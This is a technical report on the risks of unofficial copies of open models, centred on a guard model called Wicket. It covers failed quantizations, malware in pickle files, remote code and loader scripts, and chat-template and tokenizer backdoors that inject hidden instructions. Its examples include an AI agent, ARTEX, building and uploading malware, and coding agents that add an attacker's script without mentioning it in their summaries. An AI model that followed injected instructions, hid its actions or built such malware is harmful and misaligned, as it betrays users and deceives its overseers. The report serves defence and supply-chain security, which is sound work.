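All the files produced text at normal speed, without crashing or reporting an error. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit Qwen file produced a stream of unrelated words. One of the 3-bit files produced a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what it does, but not the rest of the function.

In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the Qwen and Phi files with working files from another converter, bartowski, and called them defective conversions. But bartowski uses an importance matrix, and Ollama's metadata suggested that its library had not. For the second version, Patodiya quantized the developers' weights without a matrix, and the results matched Ollama's files, though the Phi file matched only after Patodiya copied its older recipe. The bad copies were therefore faithful conversions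 of the developers' weights.

Patodiya then repeated the Qwen conversions with an importance matrix and changed nothing else. At the 2-bit level, the number of solved tasks rose from zero to 106–113 out of 164, depending on the calibration text. Two of the three 3-bit levels rose to 76–89 and 80–86. The third, Q3_K_S, still solved only 13 to 30 in all the calibrated versions Patodiya tried, including bartowski's. For comparison, Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132. At each level, versions calibrated on Python code solved 6 to 13 more tasks than those calibrated on Wikipedia articles, so a guard model might also do better with a matrix computed from the kind of messages it will screen.

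These results are strong evidence that the option matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the importance scores. When a user supplies a matrix, llama.cpp also switches to a different search procedure for 2-bit and 3-bit types, so part of the gain may come from the better search. Patodiya also did not find out why the calibrated 2-bit version did better than the calibrated 3-bit ones.

It is also hard to predict which models will fail. Ollama made its versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in the same way, without an importance matrix, and they worked, although the 2-bit one was noticeably weaker than the 4-bit one. Ollama's Phi-3.5-mini file stores 32 attention tensors with 2 bits. The current version of llama.cpp uses 3 bits for them, and that change alone raised the score from 0 to 21. Adding an importance matrix raised it to 37, about half the 4-bit version's score.

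Qwen publishes GGUF files of the 3B model at only two of the four quantization levels that fail in Ollama's library. Those two files solved 102 and 125 tasks. They aren't a clean comparison, because Qwen appears to have calibrated them by another method and they store one extra tensor. But a user who chose Qwen's 2-bit file would have had a working model, while Ollama's file with the same label solved no tasks.

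A second download doesn't always provide an independent check. Patodiya found that Ollama's failing Phi file was identical, byte for byte, to two uploads on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third upload had different metadata but the same tensors. Someone who compared these files could easily have concluded that several converters had confirmed the result.

### A 15-task screen

Running all 164 tasks on every file would take a long time, so Patodiya began with a short screen. Patodiya found the 39 tasks that 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder could all solve and kept the first 15. A file that solves fewer than nine needs a closer look. It becomes a suspect if it solves at most two while high-precision versions of the same model typically solve at least eight. Generating the answers takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card.

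All seven suspect files failed the full test. Patodiya also ran 49 other tasks on 66 files that had passed the screen, to look for failures it had missed, and none was close to total failure. This is reassuring, but 66 files are too few to rule out missed failures, and the statistical upper limit was 22 among the 223 files that the main random sample represents.

The screen detects collapse, but a file that has got worse without collapsing can pass. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks but only 10 of the 49 others, while a 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49. A model that does badly at every precision is never treated as suspect, because its high-precision versions do no better. The tasks are deliberately easy and cover only Python, and Patodiya chose them using the same model family that produced four of the seven failures. The scoring also initially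 counted one task as failed for every file because its tests ran too slowly.

Perplexity is an alternative that doesn't require running code written by a model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B it was 11.5 at 16 bits, 12.1 in the 4-bit version and 66,391 in Ollama's 2-bit version, which was clearly broken. With an importance matrix, the 2-bit figure fell to 14.4. But one of the calibrated 3-bit versions had a perplexity of about 73 and still solved 76 tasks, so a cut-off that catches every broken file might also reject some usable ones. A low perplexity also wouldn't show that a guard model's borderline verdicts are reliable.

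Patodiya recommends that registries screen every low-bit file before publishing it, then calibrate or withhold the ones that fail. This seems reasonable, since screening takes so few resources. Wicket doesn't write code, so its volunteer would need different tasks, such as messages for which the original's verdicts are known.

### Errors outside the weights

A copy can also fail even when all its weights are fine. Before a tokenizer looks up tokens, a set of rules called the pre-tokenizer splits the text into pieces, for instance at spaces, digits or punctuation. These rules vary between models, so four spaces of indentation might become a single token in one model and several in another. If a converter records the wrong rules, or none, the model receives text split differently from the text it was trained on.

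The twelve badly scoring files in Ollama's library that lack this record, all versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, show what the damage might look like. The default rule changes 6 to 8% of the tokens in a prompt, mostly in indentation and spacing, which are part of Python's grammar. Of the programs generated with these files, 59% were not valid Python, compared with 2.4% for the other files, excluding the seven failures. About half of the invalid programs had faulty indentation. The pattern fits a tokenizer error well, but a larger model from the same family is among those that work without the record.

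In another case, the low scores had a clear cause, a missing chat template. The prolific converter TheBloke uploaded a 4-bit and a 3-bit copy of deepseek-coder-6.7B to Hugging Face without one. When a template is missing, Ollama uses a generic one, whose markers differ from those the model learned. The copies solved 5 and 6 of the 15 screening tasks, and nearly all their answers continued into invented turns of conversation. When Patodiya supplied the right template without changing the weights, the scores rose to 13 and 15. On the full test, one file went from 16 solved tasks to 98 and the other from 18 to 101.

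## Malicious code that runs when a copied model is loaded

Some repositories that pose as copies of well-known models contain malicious code that runs while the user's software is opening the model. This code can usually do anything the user's own programs can, such as reading saved passwords or sending files over the internet. Attackers get it to run in four main ways: through pickle files, Python files shipped with the model, scripts that users start themselves, and flaws in the libraries that load models.

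### Pickle files

Because a pickle file is a list of instructions, an attacker can add one that runs a system command when PyTorch opens the file. The command often opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The security firm JFrog reported malicious pickle models on Hugging Face in 2024. Another firm, ReversingLabs, found models there in 2025 that opened reverse shells, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. A third, Rapid7, has traced pickle files on Hugging Face that installed trojans for controlling a computer remotely.

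PyTorch made such attacks harder in version 2.6, when its loading function began by default to accept only the instructions needed to rebuild weights. Many machines still run older versions, though, and attackers still upload pickle files.

One of these uploads got past Hugging Face's scanners in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository whose configuration described a 24-layer Qwen2 model. Real weights for such a model take up at least hundreds of megabytes, but the file in the repository was 10.2 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and every scanner on Hugging Face either reported "No issue" or had not yet run. According to halaali198, the scanners could read only the ZIP-based container that current versions of PyTorch write, while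 this file used an older one that PyTorch can still open.

Safetensors prevents this attack, but only for users who insist on it, since an uploader can convert a developer's safetensors files to pickle. Peles, in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, describes a fake DeepSeek model that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The model was in PyTorch's pickle-based format, although DeepSeek's official models use safetensors. An honest copier rarely has a reason to go back to the older format, so a pickle copy of a model released in safetensors is a useful warning sign.

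### Python files shipped with the model

When `trust_remote_code` is on, transformers runs the repository's Python files with the same rights as any other program the user starts. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.7%) and 3,193 of 68,736 ModelScope repositories (4.6%). They also read several hundred developer discussions about the setting. Some developers thought it only let the library read metadata, and others confused it with tying a download to a specific commit.

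Copying adds to the danger because users of a copy expect to turn the setting on if the original model needs it, and they then have to trust the copier. An attacker can take a harmless model, change its Python code and upload the result as a compatible or improved version. Siddiq and colleagues also point out that a dishonest download proxy could make the same change during the download.

The transformers library supplies the code for common designs such as Qwen2 and Llama, so a plain copy of one of these models shouldn't need the setting. If a user is asked to turn it on for such a copy, that is a good reason not to load the model.

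*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news article, summarises an investigation by the security firm Pluto Security into a campaign that began in September 2026. The attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 repositories disguised as small Qwen2 models for testing. The targets were people who run models on GPU servers using Xinference and GPUStack. If the victim had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the malware ran before any model loaded.

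The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still available.

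### Scripts that users run themselves

In May 2026, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its README differed from OpenAI's in one place, where it had instructions to download the repository and run a script. The malware needed neither a pickle file nor a risky setting. HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed the repository after the firm's report.

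The script first imitated an ordinary loader and produced fake training output. A function whose name suggested that it verified checksums then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that collected browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord data. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message.

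Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. Even a user who had pinned the download to one commit, and so always received the same script, could have received different malware.

HiddenLayer then found nearly identical loaders in six repositories that an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, in the style of volunteer conversions. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama open GGUF files directly, so a GGUF copy doesn't need a loader script. The homework company could avoid this attack by downloading only the GGUF file.

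### Flaws that worked with the setting off

Users who leave trust_remote_code off rely on the library to enforce that setting, but for about six months some versions of transformers did not. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-4372.

The library copied nearly every field of a model's config.json into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. If one of those fields named a second repository on Hugging Face, the library downloaded Python code from there and ran it. The model loaded normally and the user saw no warning. Pluto Security names the field, so anyone who used an affected version can search old configuration files for it.

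The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels. OSV's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), instead lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, because the firm traced the vulnerable code to a change that first shipped in 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025.

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. The release notes mentioned a security problem only briefly, among routine changes, and the public vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

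Pluto Security also estimates that the vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads during the six months. That is far higher than the number of machines at risk. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. A victim would also have had to load a malicious model, and the firm cites no real attack that used the flaw.

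Still, other flaws like it have been found. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another in transformers, in the code for the image-matching model LightGlue, where a downloaded configuration could override the user's choice to leave the setting off. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reports three more in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. PyTorch had a similar problem in 2025, when a crafted file could run code even with the restriction on pickle instructions turned on.

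Pluto Security concludes that operators should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. It recommends loading models in an isolated process that has no passwords or keys and can't freely connect to the internet. This seems right, given five such flaws in two Hugging Face libraries in one year.

Safetensors does not protect against these flaws, or against custom Python files and loader scripts, because all of them involve files stored alongside the weights.

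### Malware published by an AI agent

In November 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, published fake models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The agent, ARTEX, is a tool for attacking computer systems and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the malware, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

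On 24 November the agent published a repository named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which contained malware in place of weights. The configuration pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys from the server. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template also tried to run it. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template attack, so the main danger was to people who had turned on trust_remote_code.

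JFrog learned about the agent because the agent tested its malware on its own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran there and sent the machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an API key, a database password and the agent's task list. The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to probe another way in. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance, a "model" with no weight files. Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

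Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent was careless, but it tried several methods and changed its approach within a few hours. If other attackers use such agents, the hubs may face many more fake models than people would produce by hand.

### Why scanners missed them

Hugging Face scans more thoroughly than the other four hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared. It checks each upload for known malware and dangerous pickle instructions, and also runs commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. As of October 2025, ModelScope had no documented scanning of its own.

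Most of these tools examine model files but do little to check the Python code beside them. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the code that runs at loading. Nobody knows how much of that code was malicious, so this result doesn't give a failure rate. But in the Qwen2 campaign, according to Antipov, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise the behaviour of the attacker's Python script. Similarly, mistral-7b-utterance had no pickle file for a scanner to flag.

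Scanning the Python code as well would help, though general-purpose tools seem poor at it. Siddiq and colleagues tried YARA, which compares files with patterns taken from known malware and other sources. It flagged 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a pattern that identifies a 3D graphics format. Another tool, Bandit, mostly flagged a common and usually harmless kind of Python statement. A hub that blocked every flagged repository would mostly block honest uploaders.

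Some attacks also leave little to find in the repository. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from another site. An attacker using CVE-2026-4372 could have kept the malicious code in a second repository, so the first would have contained only a configuration field that looked like a performance setting.

Most of the evidence about these cases comes from companies that sell scanners or other security products, including HiddenLayer, JFrog and Pluto Security. They benefit when customers worry about malicious models. The basic facts seem solid, since the firms named the repositories and Hugging Face took them down. (JFrog also had little commercial reason to want the Qwen2 campaign in the news, because its own scanner had missed it.)

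Broader claims about malware on model-sharing sites deserve more caution. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for AI agents' add-ons, as "systematically compromised", with hundreds of malicious entries. But Hugging Face has more than three million public model repositories, and in the cases described here, the attackers uploaded malware through their own accounts rather than breaking into the hub or a developer's account.

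### Downloads and victims

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people an attack harmed, because a script can request the same files many times. A high count also makes a repository look trustworthy to real users. HiddenLayer suspects that the attackers inflated the fake Privacy Filter's figures. The repository's likes support this suspicion, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two formulaic patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Pluto Security cites the repository's 244,000 downloads as evidence of how far a crude attack can spread, without mentioning HiddenLayer's doubts.

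Even real downloads don't always lead to infections. The Privacy Filter malware required someone to start the script on a Windows computer, and the Qwen2 malware required trust_remote_code to be enabled. Antipov notes that Pluto Security's researchers warned against treating the 28,412 downloads of qwen2-tiny as a count of infected servers.

That campaign left some better evidence. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. So the malware ran on some real servers, but $5,000 seems very little for tens of thousands of infected machines with graphics cards.

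### Empty fakes and working models with something added

The March upload, qwen2-tiny and the agent's two named models contained no working model. Users would soon have noticed that something was wrong, but the code would already have run. Checking the file list before loading would have caught them, because a language model can't fit into 10 kilobytes or work without a weight file.

Malicious code is much harder to notice when the model it comes with works. The attack Pluto Security demonstrated could accompany a model that loads and answers normally, and the malware Düzgün found hidden in GGUF files in November 2026 also came with usable models. HiddenLayer doesn't report whether the fake Privacy Filter included OpenAI's weights.

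Testing the model's answers can't detect this kind of attack. Suppose someone copied Wicket's safetensors files and added a Python file that steals passwords. The copy would catch exactly as many harmful messages as the original, and its weights would match the laboratory's bit for bit. The homework company would also have to load the copy to test it, which would run the malicious code. The company should therefore do even its first test on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and none of the children's messages.

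## Hidden instructions and programs in chat templates and model files

Loading a model on an isolated machine protects the owner from code that runs during loading, but not from a copy that loads safely and then answers differently from the original. An attacker can make such a copy by editing the chat template or the tokenizer's vocabulary, without changing the weights. A GGUF file can also contain a complete program that stays inactive until someone starts it.

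### How a template changes the answers

A chat template runs every time the user sends a message. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language that has conditions and loops and can insert any text. Elliott (2026) writes in *The Program You Never Read* that people who scan only a model's weights leave the template, the part of the file that runs, unchecked.

Chat templates normally add text that the user didn't type. For example, the template in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*, an ordinary conversion of a small Qwen model, checks whether the application has given the model any tools, such as a web search. If it has, the template inserts a list of the tools and several sentences on how to call them. A malicious template inserts different text in the same way.

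Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack precisely. It is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, and let p be the hidden instruction. The altered template produces:

- p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
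- T(m), if it doesn't

When the trigger is present, the altered template adds an instruction to the system message, which chat models learn in training to treat as authoritative. Otherwise, the model receives the same text as before and behaves as before. The template changes only the text the model receives, not the weights that determine how it continues that text, so a tensor-by-tensor comparison of the copy's weights with the original's would show no difference.

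A guard model placed in front of a chat model can't catch instructions hidden in the chat model's template, because it screens the user's message before the template adds them. The guard's own template can also be altered. Wicket's template lists its hazard categories, and an altered version could leave one out whenever a message contained a particular word. The homework company's tests would miss this unless a test message happened to contain that word. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar backdoor in chat models that sort texts into categories, which is close to what a guard does.

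### Pillar Security's demonstration

Pillar Security demonstrated the attack in July 2025 on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, explains that the firm chose this model because the model needs a custom template to call functions, so an unusual template wouldn't make users suspicious. The altered copy told jokes and answered general questions normally. When a user asked for a web page, the template added a hidden instruction, and the model put a malicious script into the page.

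Reading the template on the model's Hugging Face page wouldn't necessarily have revealed a malicious one, because the page displayed only the first GGUF file's template. A converter's repository often holds several GGUF files at different levels of quantization, so an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a malicious one in the 4-bit version.

Pillar Security reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, answered that users are responsible for downloading models they trust. But LM Studio's program loaded templates automatically and its search page didn't show them, so users would have had to inspect each file with another tool to check its template.

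### Success rates on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, later measured how reliably the attack works. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered the same questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger, to separate the backdoor's effect from any effect of the trigger phrase. The triggers were phrases that a user might write anyway, such as a request to answer precisely.

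One test used a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Another used an instruction to include the attacker's web link visibly, in a hidden comment or in encoded form. A third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as online banking, to measure how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. The first four rows of the table are averages over all 18 models.

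| Measure | Without the backdoor active | With it active |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct factual answers | 90% | 15% |
| Visible link | 0% | 90% |
| Link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded link | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task, Mistral 8B | under 1% | 61% |
| Attacker's task, GPT-OSS 20B | under 1% | 69% |
| Attacker's task, Qwen3 8B | under 1% | 19% |

The backdoor's effect varied widely between models. With it active, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B still answered 68% correctly. Larger Llama models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they say they haven't shown a causal link.

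Qwen3 8B rarely refused in the agent test, so its low score doesn't seem to reflect caution. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In about 46% of the failed attacks, it focused on the user's task and passed over the hidden instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

The researchers also ran two complete demonstrations. In one, an agent bought goods from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, it sent the test card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a developer asked a coding agent to prepare a web application for release. The agent added the attacker's script and didn't mention it in its summary of the changes.

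The attack got past nearly every defence the two agent benchmarks offer, though not all of them, as stated in the paper's summary. On the second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, which makes the defence impractical.

The summary's "four inference engines" (programs that run models) were llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, but only three of the 18 models ran on all four, and the rest ran only on llama.cpp. The results were similar across the engines, as expected, because each one applies the same template and gives the model the same text.

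The rates also apply only when the trigger is present, and Fogel and colleagues didn't measure how often real users would type it. None of the 18 models was a guard model, so it is unknown how readily one would obey a hidden instruction.

### Checking the template itself

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scanners raised no warning. The templates contained only ordinary text and conditions, with no malware to recognise. Developers had fixed an earlier flaw, which let a template run any code, by restricting what templates can do on the user's computer. That restriction wouldn't have stopped the newer attack, which needs only features that every template uses.

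Comparing the copy's template with the developer's would reveal the change, and the researchers published a tool that does this. They consider the method impractical on a large scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons. For example, a comparison would also flag a template that marks the user's message as untrusted. In the researchers' experiment, that template and a safety prompt together raised the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 61% to 73% across seven models.

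This is a real difficulty for a hub, but much less of one for a company that uses a single model. The homework company could read the few lines that differ and ask the volunteer about them. It could also skip this check by taking Wicket's template from the laboratory's repository and only the rest of the file from the volunteer. llama.cpp lets users replace the embedded template with their own, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends.

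### Altered vocabularies

Editing the tokenizer is another way to change a model's output without modifying its weights. A model produces token numbers, and the tokenizer turns each number into text by looking it up in the vocabulary. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes HiddenLayer's demonstrations on Microsoft's Phi-4, each of which changed one vocabulary entry.

In the first, the entry was the punctuation after "https", and every web address the model wrote led through the attacker's server. In the second, the model tried to list the files in a folder, but the computer received a command to delete a file. In the third, a second tool call followed each one the model made. HiddenLayer used this to send out passwords and keys, and the server's reply contained an instruction not to mention the extra call.

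The method works with safetensors repositories and GGUF files. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models that other people train from the copy inherit the change.

Divyanshu lists classification labels among the possible targets, which would include a guard's verdicts. If someone changed Wicket's entry for "unsafe" to "safe", the company's software would read "safe" even when the model had correctly output the token for "unsafe". The vocabulary would then have two numbers for the same word. According to NVIDIA, common tokenizer software doesn't enforce a one-to-one match between numbers and strings, so it might load such a file without an error. Software that looks up the probability of the "unsafe" token by its number, instead of reading the text, would still get the correct verdict.

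An altered entry takes effect whenever the model produces its token, without the separate trigger that the template backdoor needs. A few dangerous test messages would therefore expose the change to Wicket, but a change to a rare token could go unnoticed for much longer.

A tokenizer vocabulary that differs from the developer's isn't proof of an attack. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* points out that bugs and unchecked edits can also change how a tokenizer works, sometimes so much that the same text takes two or three times as many tokens.

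### Two surveys of Hugging Face

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes how the data-analysis company Splunk surveyed GGUF templates. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models from more than 2,500 accounts. The scanner downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the metadata. After it removed duplicates, about 50 templates were left to inspect.

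None of the templates Hodgkinson examined was malicious. Hodgkinson looked especially for cases where the template on a model's page differed from the one in the file. Some did differ, but in style or structure, usually because the uploader had adapted the model to another program. Hodgkinson concluded that template attacks were plausible but that nobody seemed to be using them.

Düzgün's scan for the security project Malspark in November 2026 covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them. The scan also looked for data after the end of the weights. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

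An account called timdedid had published three of the five, all identical copies of a small Qwen3 model that it advertised to security specialists. When a message contained the phrase "What is", the template added a false system instruction that told any agent with command-line access to download a script and run it secretly. The attack would fail if the model didn't follow the instruction or the agent lacked permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

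Düzgün counts the downloads as "victims" in the headline, but the number of infected computers is unknown. According to Faisal, the download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and some of the later downloads may have come from people studying the files.

### A program planted days before its trigger

The other account, Mir2k, appeared on 22 November and created 14 repositories that day. Twelve were empty and named after models people expected from other developers. The account uploaded two working "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. Both had clean templates, but each file had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor.

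On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a line for the user to copy into Windows' command program. Doing so would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. That program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam, among other things. Loading the model or chatting with it did no harm by itself.

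The attacker also tried to hide the program from scanners. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a program. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. The 4-bit copy of Wicket, at 5 gigabytes, would be too large.

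A scanner can find the extra data without recognising the program, though, because a GGUF file's header and tensor table show where the last tensor ends. A file that continues well past that point must contain something else. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks for this and can rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged.

If the homework company had read the template of one of these models on 25 November, it would have found nothing wrong. A download two days later would have had the same name and weights but the malicious template. A review therefore applies only to the commit that was reviewed. If the company had kept its reviewed file or pinned its downloads to that commit, it would have avoided the new template. It would still have had the Windows program on its disk, but without the line that started it.

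The same problem affects surveys. Düzgün's scan took place on the day the templates changed. A day earlier, inspecting only the templates would have found nothing in Mir2k's two models.

### The copy that stayed on Ollama

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. But timdedid had also published its model in Ollama's registry as qwen3-1.7b-cyber, where it was still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick checked the registry's record without downloading the model and found the same SHA-256 hash as that of the malicious file from Hugging Face.

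This was the easiest kind of copy to find because the account had the same name on both sites, the files were identical, and Düzgün had published the hash. Ollama could have searched for that hash and removed the file two days earlier. If the attacker had changed even one metadata entry, the hash would have been different, and someone would have had to examine the template to recognise the file.

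### What the surveys could have missed

Five malicious repositories among 226,310 is about one in 45,000, so crude attacks of this kind seem to have been rare on Hugging Face in late November. The two surveys provide less evidence about careful attacks and almost none about other hubs.

Splunk's survey could not have found Mir2k's hidden program, because its scanner never read the end of a large file. The scanner may also have skipped most files. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, or roughly ten per repository, while Hodgkinson reports only about 219,000 files for nearly as many models. If the scanner usually read one file per repository, it could have missed the trick that Pillar Security described, in which the first file has a clean template and another has a malicious one.

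Malspark's survey was much broader, but it depended on recognising a malicious template among more than half a million. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker can disguise the trigger or scatter the conditions across the template, which would defeat a scanner that looks for known patterns. Both real attacks involved commands, which look out of place in a template. An instruction to recommend a certain product, or to treat one kind of message as harmless, would look much more like an ordinary system prompt.

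People could read the templates instead. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct ones among the 1.8 million files, so a small team could review them in a few weeks and then keep up with new ones. The review would still miss models that an attacker had already deleted, and it wouldn't cover vocabularies, for which neither survey reports any checks.

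## Copies whose weights have been altered

An attacker can also change the weights themselves. The altered copy has a clean template, an intact vocabulary and no code for a scanner to find, and it loads like any other model. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how a model will answer.

### Who can change them

Several parties handle Wicket's weights before they reach the homework company. Someone who re-uploads a model can change it first. A converter rewrites almost every weight, so a few additional changes are easy to hide. A thief who takes over an account can replace files under a name that users already trust. Casper and colleagues point out that such long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to determine later who was responsible.

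Attackers can also exploit a hub's own tools to alter weights. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, examined a service that converted pickle-based models on the hub to safetensors. Anyone could ask it to convert any public repository. The service loaded the pickle file and wrote a safetensors version, and a bot called SFconvertbot then proposed the new file to the repository's owner.

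HiddenLayer ran its own code inside the service by submitting a specially made pickle file. It could then have taken the bot's access token and proposed altered weights to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. Many owners would probably have accepted them, because the bot had already made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had merged some of them.

HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could tamper with every model that other people converted later. It tested this on its own imitation of the service. It didn't take the token or name any model that someone had altered this way.

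HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. Neither company seems to have described a fix publicly. PyTorch's stricter loading default should block a file like HiddenLayer's if the service uses version 2.6 or later. Owners who accepted the bot's files at the time can compare them tensor by tensor with the original pickle files.

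In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system got into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset and obtained several credentials that the company's services used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face closed the entry point, replaced the credentials and found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### One changed fact

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes an early demonstration, from 2023, in which they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used a published technique called ROME, which adjusts a model's weights to change one fact and leave others as they were. They then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they revealed what they had done.

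On a benchmark called ToxiGen, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is less striking than it sounds. ToxiGen is about hateful language, and there is little reason why a change to the moon landing should affect it. But the general point holds for other benchmarks too, because none of them asks about every fact, and one more wrong answer among thousands looks like chance. (Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for proving where a model came from.)

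A dishonest converter can hide a similar edit among ordinary rounding errors. Liu and Tsai looked for a statistical test to distinguish tampering from the small differences between honest conversions made on different computers. They measured each change in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. In a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a typical difference between honest conversions was 0.014 standard deviations, while changing a weight's code by one step moved the weight by about 0.27. A test that counted changes above 0.1 could therefore detect random tampering if it affected enough weights.

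The test failed to detect a deliberate edit. Liu and Tsai changed only the row of weights for one token. The file stores this row with 6 bits per weight, which allows finer steps, so they could keep every change at or below 0.1. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It also answered a factual question incorrectly, but still completed "two plus two equals" correctly.

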